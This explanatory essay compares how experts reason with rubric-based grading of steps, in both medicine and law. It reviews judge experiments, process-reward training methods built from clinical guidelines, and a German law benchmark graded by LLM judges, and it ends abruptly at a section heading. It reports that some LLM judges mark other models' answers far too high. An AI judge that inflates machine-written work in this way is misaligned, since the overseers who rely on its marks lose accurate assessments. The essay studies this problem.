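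Experts may score lower on a rubric that rewards completeness. Suppose the specialist's entire note reads: "Contrast nephropathy, day 1, in a 70-year-old diabetic. Recheck creatinine tomorrow." On the R-IDEA scale for admission notes, a grader might give it 4 points for the summary and 1 for the explanation, but none for listing alternative diagnoses or arguing against one. The total of 5 is below the cut-off for high-quality documentation. The longer note about the same patient scored 9, although both doctors reached the same diagnosis.

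It is less clear how often this happens. Senior physicians scored higher than residents in the results that Brodeur and colleagues compared with those of AI models, but those doctors were working through a teaching programme and may have expected to explain themselves. *'Tell me what you know'* cites research showing that even experienced people tend to spell out their summary concepts when asked to explain. The penalty is more likely when graders mark notes that doctors wrote for colleagues.

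An AI developer can ask a model for the full explanation, but rewarding completeness in training would push the model towards writing like an advanced student. The research on expertise gives no reason to think this would make it diagnose like a specialist.

### Hunches and written opinions

In 1929, Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, made a similar claim about his own work. He described studying the material in a case, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about the right result. The reasoning in the published opinion came afterwards. The legal realists, including Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn, extended this into a general criticism of courts. They argued that judges often decide cases by their response to the facts and use legal rules to justify the result.

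A hunch may also change how the judge sees the evidence. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay from the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes psychological studies in which a tentative conclusion made supporting evidence seem stronger and opposing evidence weaker. A judge affected this way could sincerely believe that the written reasons had decided the case.

Formalists reply that legal rules settle most disputes whatever the judge feels, and that a judge who can't find legal support for a hunch has to abandon it. There is good evidence that rules can bind judges. After the US Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), every American court followed the ruling, including those that had decided the other way. However, lower courts also knew that the Supreme Court would reverse them if they didn't follow it.

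Ronald Dworkin argued instead that moral judgement is part of legal reasoning, because the correct decision follows from the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. A judge's sense that a result is unfair may reflect a legal principle that nobody has yet stated. The judge must then state the principle and be willing to apply it in other cases, even to people the judge dislikes.

Both replies can hold even if the hunch comes before the argument. The realists' more damaging claim is that the stated reasons may have little influence on the result.

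### Thirty-two judges and two generals

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested this claim on 32 US federal judges. Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal modelled on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent weapons, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing it was committing atrocities. A lower court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The only legal question was whether the offence requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not specifically directed at them, so he would go free if the requirement existed.

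Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things, one of which was the earlier decision that the judge received. In *Vasiljević*, the tribunal had described aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime, which favoured the general. In *Šainović*, it had rejected that requirement. Neither decision was a strong precedent, because the facts differed or the relevant remarks were arguably dicta, meaning comments that were not needed to decide the case.

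The other difference was the general. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation, while Borislav Vuković was a Serb nationalist who had said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Regret might affect the length of a sentence, but it is irrelevant to whether the general had aided the crimes.

The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's decision. These are the numbers who upheld the conviction:

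| Defendant | Precedent favoured him | Precedent went against him |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat, sympathetic | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Vuković, unsympathetic | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |

Overall, 41% of the judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 87% upheld Vuković's, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The precedent made almost no difference. When it favoured the defendant, 64% upheld the conviction, compared with 61% when it went against him. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's identity.

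The gap may be smaller than it looks, because three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, as their written reasons support the opposite result. Correcting those entries reduces the gap to about 40 points, and leaving out the three other judges who gave no real reasons reduces it to about 33.

In their reasons, the judges discussed the statute, the precedent and the policy consequences. Spamann and Klöhn report that no judge mentioned the defendants' characters. The one slight exception is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

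The judges could find a respectable legal argument for either result. One declined to follow *Vasiljević* because its remark was dicta. Another conceded that the remark in *Šainović* was also dicta, but wanted to make it law. Among the judges who discussed *Šainović*, all five in Vuković's case followed it, compared with three of six in Horvat's. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest how sympathy could affect a decision without appearing in the opinion. An examiner could find an issue, a rule and an application in many of these opinions and still be unable to detect the influence of the defendant's character.

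The experiment can't show which judges were influenced in this way, and some may well have decided for exactly the reasons they gave. Later studies found much weaker effects of sympathy. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) combined the American results with those from six other countries, for a total of 299 judges. Judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction 9 percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The American judges contributed much of that gap, which was probably only about 5 points in the other countries.

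Precedent had little effect even when some judges outside the United States received a disguised version of a real decision on the same facts. They upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges who received a precedent pointing the other way. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the result, and no evidence that sympathy did.

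The first study probably exaggerated the effect of sympathy, but the finding that law had a weak effect has held up better. The judges were deciding contested cases with no threat of reversal, so that finding may not extend to cases where the rule is clear and a higher court enforces it.

### The same appeal before a language model

Law students responded to the case very differently. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave it to 91 students at elite American law schools. The precedent affected their decisions, but the defendant's character did not.

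Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner described a later experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

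Posner and Saran see the model's formalism as a weakness. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a model that resembles students may lack an experienced judge's sense of when a rule would produce injustice. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their study that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, goes further and attributes the formalism to the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts on one model cannot establish that.

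Their main argument is also hard to apply to this case. Horvat's regret had no bearing on his guilt, so the judges' leniency looks more like bias than wisdom. Dworkin's theory would not justify it either, because no principle of criminal law excuses a man for helping murderers if he is sorry later. But the precedents were weak and a judge could reasonably give them little weight, so the model's close adherence to them is not clearly a strength.

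Posner suggests that AI models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions and have no access to the motives behind them. If so, formal legal steps may describe a model's decisions better than they describe a judge's. GPT-4o's verdicts did at least change with the precedent. Criteria drawn from the same published opinions would reinforce a model's tendency to follow the formal steps.

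### What the four steps leave out

Even as a description of argument, IRAC is incomplete. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use it to organise their discussion but stress that real legal argument is far more complicated, and point out that IRAC has no step for establishing the facts. In the dispute over the chewed bicycle saddle, everyone agreed that the dog did it. If Anna denied this and nobody had seen it happen, the court would have to weigh the evidence. A judge can't refuse to decide because the evidence is unclear, so the court would then apply the burden of proof, which would normally mean that Carla loses.

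Choosing the rule can also take several steps, and an answer in correct IRAC form can still get them wrong, for example by applying a repealed statute. A court may have to work out which country's law applies, which version was in force at the time, and whether a special statute displaces a general one.

Some decisions may not be reducible to a list of steps. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that judging goes beyond following rules when a case is new, when a legal standard is too imprecise to settle it, or when the competing considerations can't be measured on a common scale. Anna's case involves an imprecise standard, since lawyers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether she was the dog's keeper.

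### Reasons owed to other people

The usual reply to the realists separates discovery from justification. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge thought of a result from whether the law supports it. Similarly, guessing a theorem first does not make its proof any worse.

A standard for written reasons can serve patients, litigants and reviewers even if it doesn't describe how doctors and judges actually think. A patient needs the doctor's reasons to decide whether to accept a treatment, and the losing side in a lawsuit needs the judge's reasons to decide whether to appeal. Linna and Linna say that every step of a legal decision must be justifiable so that the parties, higher courts and the public can scrutinise it.

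But the comparison with mathematics is limited, because a valid proof leaves only one possible answer, while Spamann and Klöhn's judges could write acceptable opinions for either side. In such a case, a standard of justification can exclude indefensible answers, but something else may decide between the defensible ones.

The reply works best for checks on live work. If a model cites a wrong blood pressure reading to rule out dehydration, a doctor can catch the error by checking the chart, however the model actually reached its diagnosis.

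The reply justifies using step criteria in pre-release tests to measure how well a model explains its answers, but not treating the score as a measure of diagnostic or judicial skill. A developer would have to test that skill separately and, because of content specificity, in each field where people will use the model.

A training reward is defensible on the same grounds if the aim is better explanations. Some developers hope that rewarding good steps will also improve the model's answers. The reply doesn't support that hope, and neither does the research on expert doctors, who often reach their answers without these steps. Only experiments on models can settle the question.

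Step criteria also cannot show that a decision was free of bias. Spamann and Klöhn found the effect of the defendant's character by comparing decisions about two generals, and a reader of a single opinion could not have detected it. A developer can easily run this comparison on an AI model by submitting the same file twice, once with Horvat as the defendant and once with Vuković, and checking whether the verdict changes. However, the test will find only the biases that someone thinks to look for.

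## Can clinical guidelines be turned into rewards for each step?

Clinical guidelines are the most obvious source of criteria for judging reasoning steps in medicine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried four ways of turning them into rewards. One team had a model check each step against guidelines and textbooks. Another scored steps by how well they used medical evidence. A third wrote a program to check the steps of a guideline that is already a fixed procedure, and a fourth rewarded models for taking plausible paths through guideline flowcharts.

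In these experiments, better steps usually produced better answers, as long as training also rewarded the right answer. The research on expert doctors gave no reason to expect this. In three of the four methods, however, judging whether a step is good depends on already knowing the answer.

### Looking up each step

Labels made by counting successful continuations are least reliable on hard questions. If a model almost never reaches the right answer, nearly every continuation fails, so sound early steps get the same low labels as bad ones. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) instead labelled steps using retrieved medical texts. They had a small model write 16 solutions to each exam question, then searched four collections for relevant passages: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a clinical reference library and texts on rare diseases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read the passages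 and marked each step 1 or 0. Labelling the training set cost about $20. The process reward model trained on these labels also reads retrieved passages whenever it scores a new answer.

To test the labels, two senior medical students marked 180 steps from solutions to six questions, and a physician reviewed their marks. These are the correlations between each kind of label and the human marks, where 1 would be perfect:

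| Questions | Gemini with documents | Share of continuations that succeed | Whether any continuation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Harder (model right less than 10% of the time) | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Six questions are few, but the continuation labels deteriorate where one would expect them to.

Gemini's labels still depend partly on the outcome. Its instructions included the correct answer and required a score of 0 for any explanation that didn't match it. They also described the solutions as wrong, so it is unclear whether Gemini looked for false steps in solutions that reached the right answer. In the kidney example, a passage defining acute kidney injury would expose the false rule that any creatinine above 1.3 is enough for the diagnosis, but to catch the error the labeller would have to examine a solution whose diagnosis is correct.

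Med-PRM helped pick better answers. Yun and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each question in seven medical tests. Taking the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 70.0%. Choosing the solution that a reward model trained on continuation labels scored highest gave 69.0% or 67.5%, depending on the kind of label, while choosing with Med-PRM gave 72.4%. This is good evidence for having a strong model judge the steps directly, but weaker evidence for using guidelines, because the passages could come from a textbook and a version of Med-PRM with no documents also beat the reward models trained on continuations.

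### Fifteen yes-or-no questions about evidence

Guideline writers follow evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing medical decisions on the best available research. Its five parts are asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the result. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to turn these parts into 15 yes-or-no criteria for models that can search a medical library before answering.

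| Part | Steps it applies to | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | Restates the clinical question; picks out the findings that decide it; narrows it to something answerable |
| Acquire | Any search | Names a gap in knowledge and searches for it; moves beyond earlier searches; keeps key details, such as "in children", in the query |
| Appraise | Any step after a search has returned passages | Reports the passages accurately; names conflicts between them; admits when they don't answer the question |
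| Apply | Any step after a search has returned passages | Checks that the evidence fits this patient; cites evidence when ruling out alternatives; prefers the most direct or authoritative evidence |
| Assess | The final answer | Admits uncertainty; tests an early hypothesis before settling; names a trade-off, such as benefit against harm |

One step can fall under several parts. Suppose a model starts the kidney case by searching for the definition of acute kidney injury, reads the results and answers. An LLM judge would apply the Ask and Acquire criteria to the search and the other nine criteria to the answer. The judge scores each step using the passages the model has just read and does not need the correct answer. Of the four methods, only FaithMed has criteria that a hospital could apply directly to a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

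However, they would not always catch the false creatinine rule. If the model cited a passage for the rule, the judge could see that the passage did not support it. But if the model stated the rule without a citation, it would not break the criterion on accurate reporting, which covers only cited claims. The R-IDEA scale for admission notes has a similar gap.

Zhang and colleagues began with 26 criteria and tested them on 300 model-written solutions. They merged criteria whose scores were closely correlated, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of solutions met. After three rounds, 15 were left for a medical expert to edit. Removing criteria this way is sensible for a training reward, because a criterion that every attempt meets can't separate better attempts from worse ones. But it would be a poor way to choose criteria for live work, because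 it would remove "does not recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic" if models met it 99 times in 100, even though that would still be the most important item on the list.

The problem with the criterion about testing an early hypothesis is that a specialist who recognised the disease at once and wrote down the reasons would not meet it. The criterion requires a model to name a tempting answer and explain why it rejected that answer.

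### Rewarding a step or the whole answer

FaithMed combines the criteria with a reward for the right answer. During training, the model attempts each question eight times. An attempt gains credit if its answer is right, and each step gains or loses a little more depending on how many criteria it meets compared with similar steps in the other attempts:

credit for a step = answer score + 0.05 × step score

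Both scores are measured in standard deviations from the comparison group's average. If half the attempts are right, the right ones have an answer score of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A step that is two standard deviations better than its peers gets 1.1 in a right attempt and −0.9 in a wrong one. So training still discourages an excellent step in a wrong attempt, though slightly less than it discourages a poor one.

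Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler rewards. One depends only on the final answer. The other adds the criteria but combines them into a single score that every step in the attempt shares. They tested models of two sizes, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, both with and without a first stage in which the model imitated solutions by a stronger one. These are the average accuracies on seven medical tests:

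| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Final answer and criteria, one score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Final answer and criteria, one score per step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without imitation, step-level rewards beat final-answer rewards by 6.8 and 4.7 points, or about 5.8 on average. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.8 points, which these results do not support. After imitation, the advantage shrinks to 1.1 and 2.1 points. More than half of the 4B model's 4.7-point gain comes from a test of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Its accuracy on a set of general health questions fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

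A single score for the whole attempt hardly helped, and it did harm when used after imitation training. This is probably because it gives steps credit or blame for things they don't affect. For example, a well-chosen first search loses credit if the final answer, three steps later, doesn't mention a trade-off. Professional graders can avoid this by marking each part of an answer separately, as German law examiners do with a point scheme.

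The trained models also met more of the criteria. For the 4B model, the average score rose from 30.2 to 53.9 for Acquire and from 9.0 to 19.1 for Assess, on a scale of 0 to 100. Some improvement was to be expected because training rewarded these same criteria. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because the criteria do not mention the answer.

### A guideline that is already a procedure

Some medical guidance leaves little to interpret. The authors of a systematic review, which combines the results of many trials, must judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews, has a detailed tool for judging this risk of bias. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, turned the assessment into short lists of questions with fixed answers. For randomisation, a program goes through four questions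 and stops at the first bad answer:

1. Does the report explain how the researchers assigned patients to groups? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could someone have predicted the next assignment? If so, the risk is moderate.
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start of the trial likely? If so, the risk is high.

If the trial passes all four questions, the risk is low. For a hypothetical trial that assigned patients by date of birth, the assessment would stop at question 2 with a rating of high risk.

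During training, a program gives the model points for each correct step and for the correct final rating. Pronesti and colleagues call this a verifiable process reward because no LLM judge is involved in the scoring. But a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the step answers that the program treats as correct. The researchers gave it each trial and the experts' rating, and instructed it to produce steps that justified the rating. Two master's students checked 20 of the results and found 96.7% of the step answers correct.

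That check is small, and wrong steps can lead to the right rating. If the experts rated a trial as high-risk because the groups were imbalanced, Llama could justify the rating by wrongly calling the assignment method non-random. The program would then reward a model for making the same mistake. Knowing the rating probably helped Llama a lot, since without it Llama got only 68.4% of ratings right on the main test set.

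Even so, step rewards improved a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on all three test sets:

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Reward for the final rating | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| Reward for the final rating and the steps | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

The gain is largest on CochraneForest, which comes from the same family of datasets as most of the training data.

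Pronesti and colleagues also tried replacing the program with models that score steps. Accuracy on CochraneForest was 78.2% with a general-purpose LLM judge and 76.8% with Med-PRM. Both results are below the 81.5% achieved by training with the final rating alone, although the researchers write that such judges improve on it. Med-PRM was trained on exam questions, so its poor result may show only that a step checker doesn't transfer well to a different medical task.

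Another experiment removed the reward for the final rating but kept the step rewards. Accuracy dropped from 87.9% to 40.2%. This is surprising because anyone who answers all the questions correctly can work out the rating from the rules. The model must have failed either to learn the step answers or to apply the rules to them.

### Applying the rules without a slip

Even strong models make mistakes when they apply these rules themselves. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on the newer version of Cochrane's tool, which has 22 questions in five domains. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each domain, and the worst domain sets the overall rating. The researchers checked whether each model's ratings followed from its own answers, whether or not those answers were true. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best:

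| What has to be consistent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| A question is skipped exactly when earlier answers make it irrelevant | 98.9% of questions |
| A domain's rating follows from the answers | 87.6% of domains |
| All five domain ratings follow from the answers | 46.8% of assessments |
| The overall rating follows from the domain ratings | 99.6% of assessments |
| Everything is consistent | 45.1% of assessments |

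The fall from 98.9% to 45.1%, which Huang and colleagues describe as a catastrophic compounding of errors, is mostly the result of multiplying the rates for five domains. Gemini's rates were 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1%. If mistakes in each domain were independent of mistakes in the others, all five ratings would be consistent 47% of the time, close to the observed 45.1%. The weakest domain, at 58.5%, concerns departures from the treatment that the trial had planned.

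A developer can prevent this kind of mistake by having the model answer the questions and a program calculate the ratings. Huang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. Human graders could then focus on whether the answers are true, which no fixed rule can determine.

### Several valid paths to one answer

Most guidelines leave more room for choice than Cochrane's tool. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (October 2026) presents GUIDER, a training method that deals with two difficulties that this creates.

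More than one sequence of steps can lead to the same recommendation. For a patient with chest pain, for example, British and Brazilian guidelines recommend the same blood test after different steps.

The other is the path–answer gap, which means that valid reasoning does not by itself determine the correct answer for the case. For example, a guideline path may end with "the patient is eligible for surgery" when the question is which operation to perform. A model can follow the path correctly and still choose the wrong operation.

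GUIDER trains one model in two roles. In one role it proposes several guideline paths for a case, and in the other it writes its own path and an answer. Three numbers determine the reward. Coverage is the share of steps in an annotated reference path that a proposed path includes. Overlap is the share of words that the proposed path has in common with the path the model wrote with its answer. The temperature controls how strongly the reward favours proposals with high coverage. The reward is then:

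weight of a proposed path = e^(coverage ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all proposed paths

process reward = the sum, over all proposed paths, of weight × coverage × overlap

total reward = 1 + 0.2 × process reward if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose a model proposes two paths for treating the kidney patient, and the temperature is 0.5:

| | Path A | Path B |
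|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Overlap with the model's own path | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the process reward | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The process reward is about 0.47. If the answer is right, the total reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 1.09. If the answer is wrong, the total is 0, however good the model's path was.

GUIDER only partly solves path multiplicity, because it still measures every proposal against one reference path. Suppose path B comes from another guideline and is just as valid as A. If a model followed one path word for word and shared 20% of its words with the other, its process reward would be 0.76 for following A but 0.28 for following B. The difference is small next to the 1 point for a right answer. But training compares attempts at the same question, so when all of them are right, only the process reward separates them, and the model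 learns to prefer A.

### Accuracy against adherence

The GUIDER experiments used MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions based on cancer guidelines. They used weighted accuracy to score the answers, and GPT-5.4 compared the model's path with the reference path to measure adherence.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate right answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
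| Imitate right answers, then reward them | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate right answers and reference paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate right answers and reference paths, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model to imitate reference paths greatly improved its adherence but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. This example of the path–answer gap shows that a model trained to follow guidelines won't necessarily choose better treatments. GUIDER improved both measures and scored higher than FaithMed's method, which reached 77.8 for accuracy and 66.9 for adherence with the same underlying model.

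The use of several paths explains only part of GUIDER's advantage. With a single proposed path, it reached an accuracy of 77.1, compared with 68.2 for rewarding the reference path directly. Increasing the number of proposed paths from one to four added 5.4 points, and increasing it to eight brought no further gain. The rest of the advantage must come from other features, such as withholding the process reward when the answer is wrong.

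### Do shared words show clinical agreement?

GUIDER computes the overlap between two paths by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the total number of distinct words across both. It first drops common words and anything of one or two characters, which removes some of the most important information in a guideline.

One of the paper's examples is a woman with relapsed lung cancer and an ECOG performance status of 3, which means she spends more than half her waking hours in a bed or chair. Her status is the reason for choosing palliative care. A patient with a status of 1 can't do heavy work but is otherwise active, and might well have more chemotherapy. Because the digit disappears, "ECOG performance status 3" and "ECOG performance status 1" count as identical. So do "kidney injury" and "no kidney injury". But "creatinine has risen" and "renal function is worsening" share no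 words, so their overlap is 0, although a doctor would treat them as much the same finding.

Withholding the process reward from wrong answers reduces the chance of rewarding wrong steps, since a model that misreads the performance status will usually choose the wrong treatment. It doesn't help when a wrong step precedes the right answer, which is the case step criteria are supposed to catch. The paper acknowledges that word overlap can miss equivalent statements and suggests matching by meaning or using a method that clinicians have validated.

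The adherence scores are more trustworthy than the training reward, because GPT-5.4 was told to judge clinical equivalence and ignore exact wording. But GPT-5.4 compared each path with a single reference path, so a model that followed a different valid guideline could still get a low score.

Word overlap also affects one of Huang and colleagues' main findings. They call a correct rating a blind guess if the sentences the model quotes from the trial report do not closely match the ones experts quoted. At a strict threshold of 0.9, 46.5% of all ratings by Gemini 3 Flash counted as blind guesses, compared with 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1. In some of these cases the model may have been guessing, but in others it may have quoted a different sentence that supports the same rating.

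### What counts as a step in a clinical note?

All four methods apply to questions with a known answer, but much medical writing has no such answer. For example, a doctor's note after a consultation records symptoms, findings and plans, and two good notes about the same patient can differ a great deal.

In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025), Hanyin Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to check clinical notes step by step. They treated units of the note as its steps, so a step need not be an inference from the one before. To get labels, they planted realistic errors in good notes with advice from clinicians, so they knew where the errors were without asking a grader. Their reward model could tell the original notes from the altered ones 98.8% of the time. It was much worse at predicting which note physicians would prefer, with an accuracy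 of 56.2%.

The difference suggests that a checker can become very good at finding planted errors without learning everything that makes a note good. It will also be weakest on errors that nobody thought to plant. A list such as MedPRMBench's 14 error types could help developers plant a wider range of errors.

### Guidelines that conflict, age or do not fit

A reward based on a guideline can only be as good as the guideline, and guidelines disagree. Since 2017, the main American guideline has defined high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while European guidelines have kept the threshold at 140/90. For a patient with a reading of 135/85, the step "this patient has high blood pressure" is correct under the American guideline but not the European ones. A fair criterion would accept either answer if the model named the guideline it used and had a reason to use it for this patient. FaithMed's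 criteria come closest to this, because they reward a model for pointing out a conflict between sources.

Guidelines also go out of date. Until 2021, the equation that many American laboratories used to estimate kidney function gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine. Specialist societies then recommended an equation without race. A step that used the old equation would have passed in 2020 and should fail now. The GUIDER paper warns that its method could produce fluent but outdated recommendations, and that guidelines, most of which come from rich countries, can contain contested assumptions about demographic groups.

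The four methods differ in how easily a developer can update them when a guideline changes. Med-PRM reads documents each time it scores an answer, so replacing the old guideline in its library may be enough. A model trained with GUIDER works without looking anything up, which makes it simpler to use, but the developer has to retrain it. FaithMed's criteria contain no treatment rules, so they should go out of date slowly, provided that the library the model searches is current.

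Patients with several diseases are a harder problem, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. In 2005, Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the relevant guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common chronic conditions. She would have had to take 12 medicines, some of which could interact badly with each other or with her other diseases. Each prescription would pass a check against its guideline, but the combined plan could still harm her.

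The kidney patient's case is a simpler version of this problem. Her diabetes guideline may recommend metformin, but doctors often stop it during acute kidney injury because it can build up in the body. GUIDER pairs each training case with one guideline, so a model that paused the metformin could lose credit for departing from the diabetes guideline. A better criterion would be "follows the guideline, or gives a reason specific to this patient for departing from it". A program can check whether the model followed the guideline, but a doctor would often have to judge whether the reason is good enough.

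## What happens when legal steps are used to grade and train models?

Most legal disputes have no equivalent of a clinical guideline, which sets out what a doctor should have done. Researchers have therefore taken their step criteria from law-school marking schemes, judges' reasons in real cases, and lawyers who wrote criteria for the purpose. Their experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that strong models now produce nearly all the steps a law examiner expects. It is less clear whether answers with more complete steps also reach better conclusions. Several of the experiments also treat one court's judgment as the right answer to a question on which judges can disagree.

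### A German marking scheme applied to models

BenGER, the German benchmark from May 2026, uses the Gutachtenstil-based scheme described earlier. These are its weights:

| Heading | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Knowledge of definitions, statutes and scholarly debates | 15 |
| Subsumtion (tying the facts to the definitions) | 15 |
| Spotting the issues | 10 |
| Citing the right legal basis | 10 |
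| Depth on the hardest points | 10 |
| Following the four-step method | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
| Terminology | 3 |
| Citation style and care | 2 |

The LLM judge's instructions include two rules from German practice: it must give comparable points to a defensible answer that differs from the reference solution, and it must not punish one mistake twice. If a student wrongly decides that Ben was still the keeper of the dog that chewed Carla's saddle, the judge takes off points there, but marks the later analysis of Ben's liability as if that decision were right. Lightman's labellers mostly stopped at the first wrong step, so they gave no credit for good work after it.

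Nagl and colleagues gave 12 models 581 published exam cases and 15 new ones. For comparison, 33 people, mostly law students, trainees and recent graduates, wrote 220 answers to the new cases, with two hours for each. They wrote 65 without AI and 155 with whatever AI tools they liked. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, gave these average marks out of 100, where 50 is a pass:

| | Published cases | Passed | New cases | Passed |
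|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 68.3 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 66.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 69.3 | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.1 | 45% | 56.1 | 67% |
| Llama 4 | 36.1 | 4% | 37.8 | 20% |
| People without AI | – | – | 50.0 | 52% |
| People with AI | – | – | 65.7 | 88% |

AI tools raised people's performance only to about the level the leading models reached alone. Few of these people were experienced lawyers, and five had no legal training.

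Grading under separate headings revealed two faults in the models' answers that a grader who looked only at the layout would have missed. About a fifth of the leading models' answers to the published cases ran to more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for both Subsumtion and depth. Models with downloadable weights built a well-formed argument on the wrong statute in 11% of their answers, compared with 3% for the leading models.

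The marks for reasoning and result hardly ever diverged. Of 6,959 answers to the published cases, only 18 combined a correct result with weak Subsumtion, and only 16 combined a wrong result with sound Subsumtion. In the hospital cases, by contrast, up to one in five correct verdicts rested on a prohibited shortcut. Legal reasoning may be more closely tied to its result. But the judge marked all ten headings at once, with access to the reference solution, so its assessment of the result may have influenced its marks for the steps.

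### Does the judge mark like a human examiner?

To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues had three people mark each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written them. The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60, but both figures come from the 30 answers that people wrote, half of them with AI. Agreement was lower on the 15 that models wrote:

| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the average human mark | Written by people | Written by models |
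|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on pass or fail (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference, in points out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The human markers often disagreed too, with the highest and lowest of the three marks for an answer 23.9 points apart on average. This is consistent with the wide spread Hufeld found among German examiners. If marks follow a bell curve, a 23.9-point gap implies that a fourth human marker would typically differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points. By that measure, the judge does about as well as another human marker.

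Nagl and colleagues also used a more direct test. They removed one human marker at a time and checked whether the judge or that marker came closer to the remaining two. The judge did at least as well as the removed marker in 62% of comparisons on average for answers written by people, but in only 41% for answers written by models. Of the six models they tried as judges, two passed the test on human-written answers and none passed on model-written ones.

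Fifteen answers are too few to be sure the drop is real. Humans agreed with each other almost as well on machine-written answers as on answers people wrote without AI, so the drop doesn't seem to come from machine-written answers being harder to mark. Some judges also marked other models' answers far too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked people's answers 6.8 points above the human average and models' answers 18.2 points above it. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no such bias.

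For AI oversight, the relevant figures are those for machine-written answers. They support using LLM judges to rank models, since all six judges put the 12 models in nearly the same order (rank correlations with the main judge of 0.92 or more). They give much less support to using a fixed pass mark, because the pass rate for the same answers to the new cases ranged from 58% with the strictest judge to 88% with the most lenient.

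### Turning a judgment into a tree of issues

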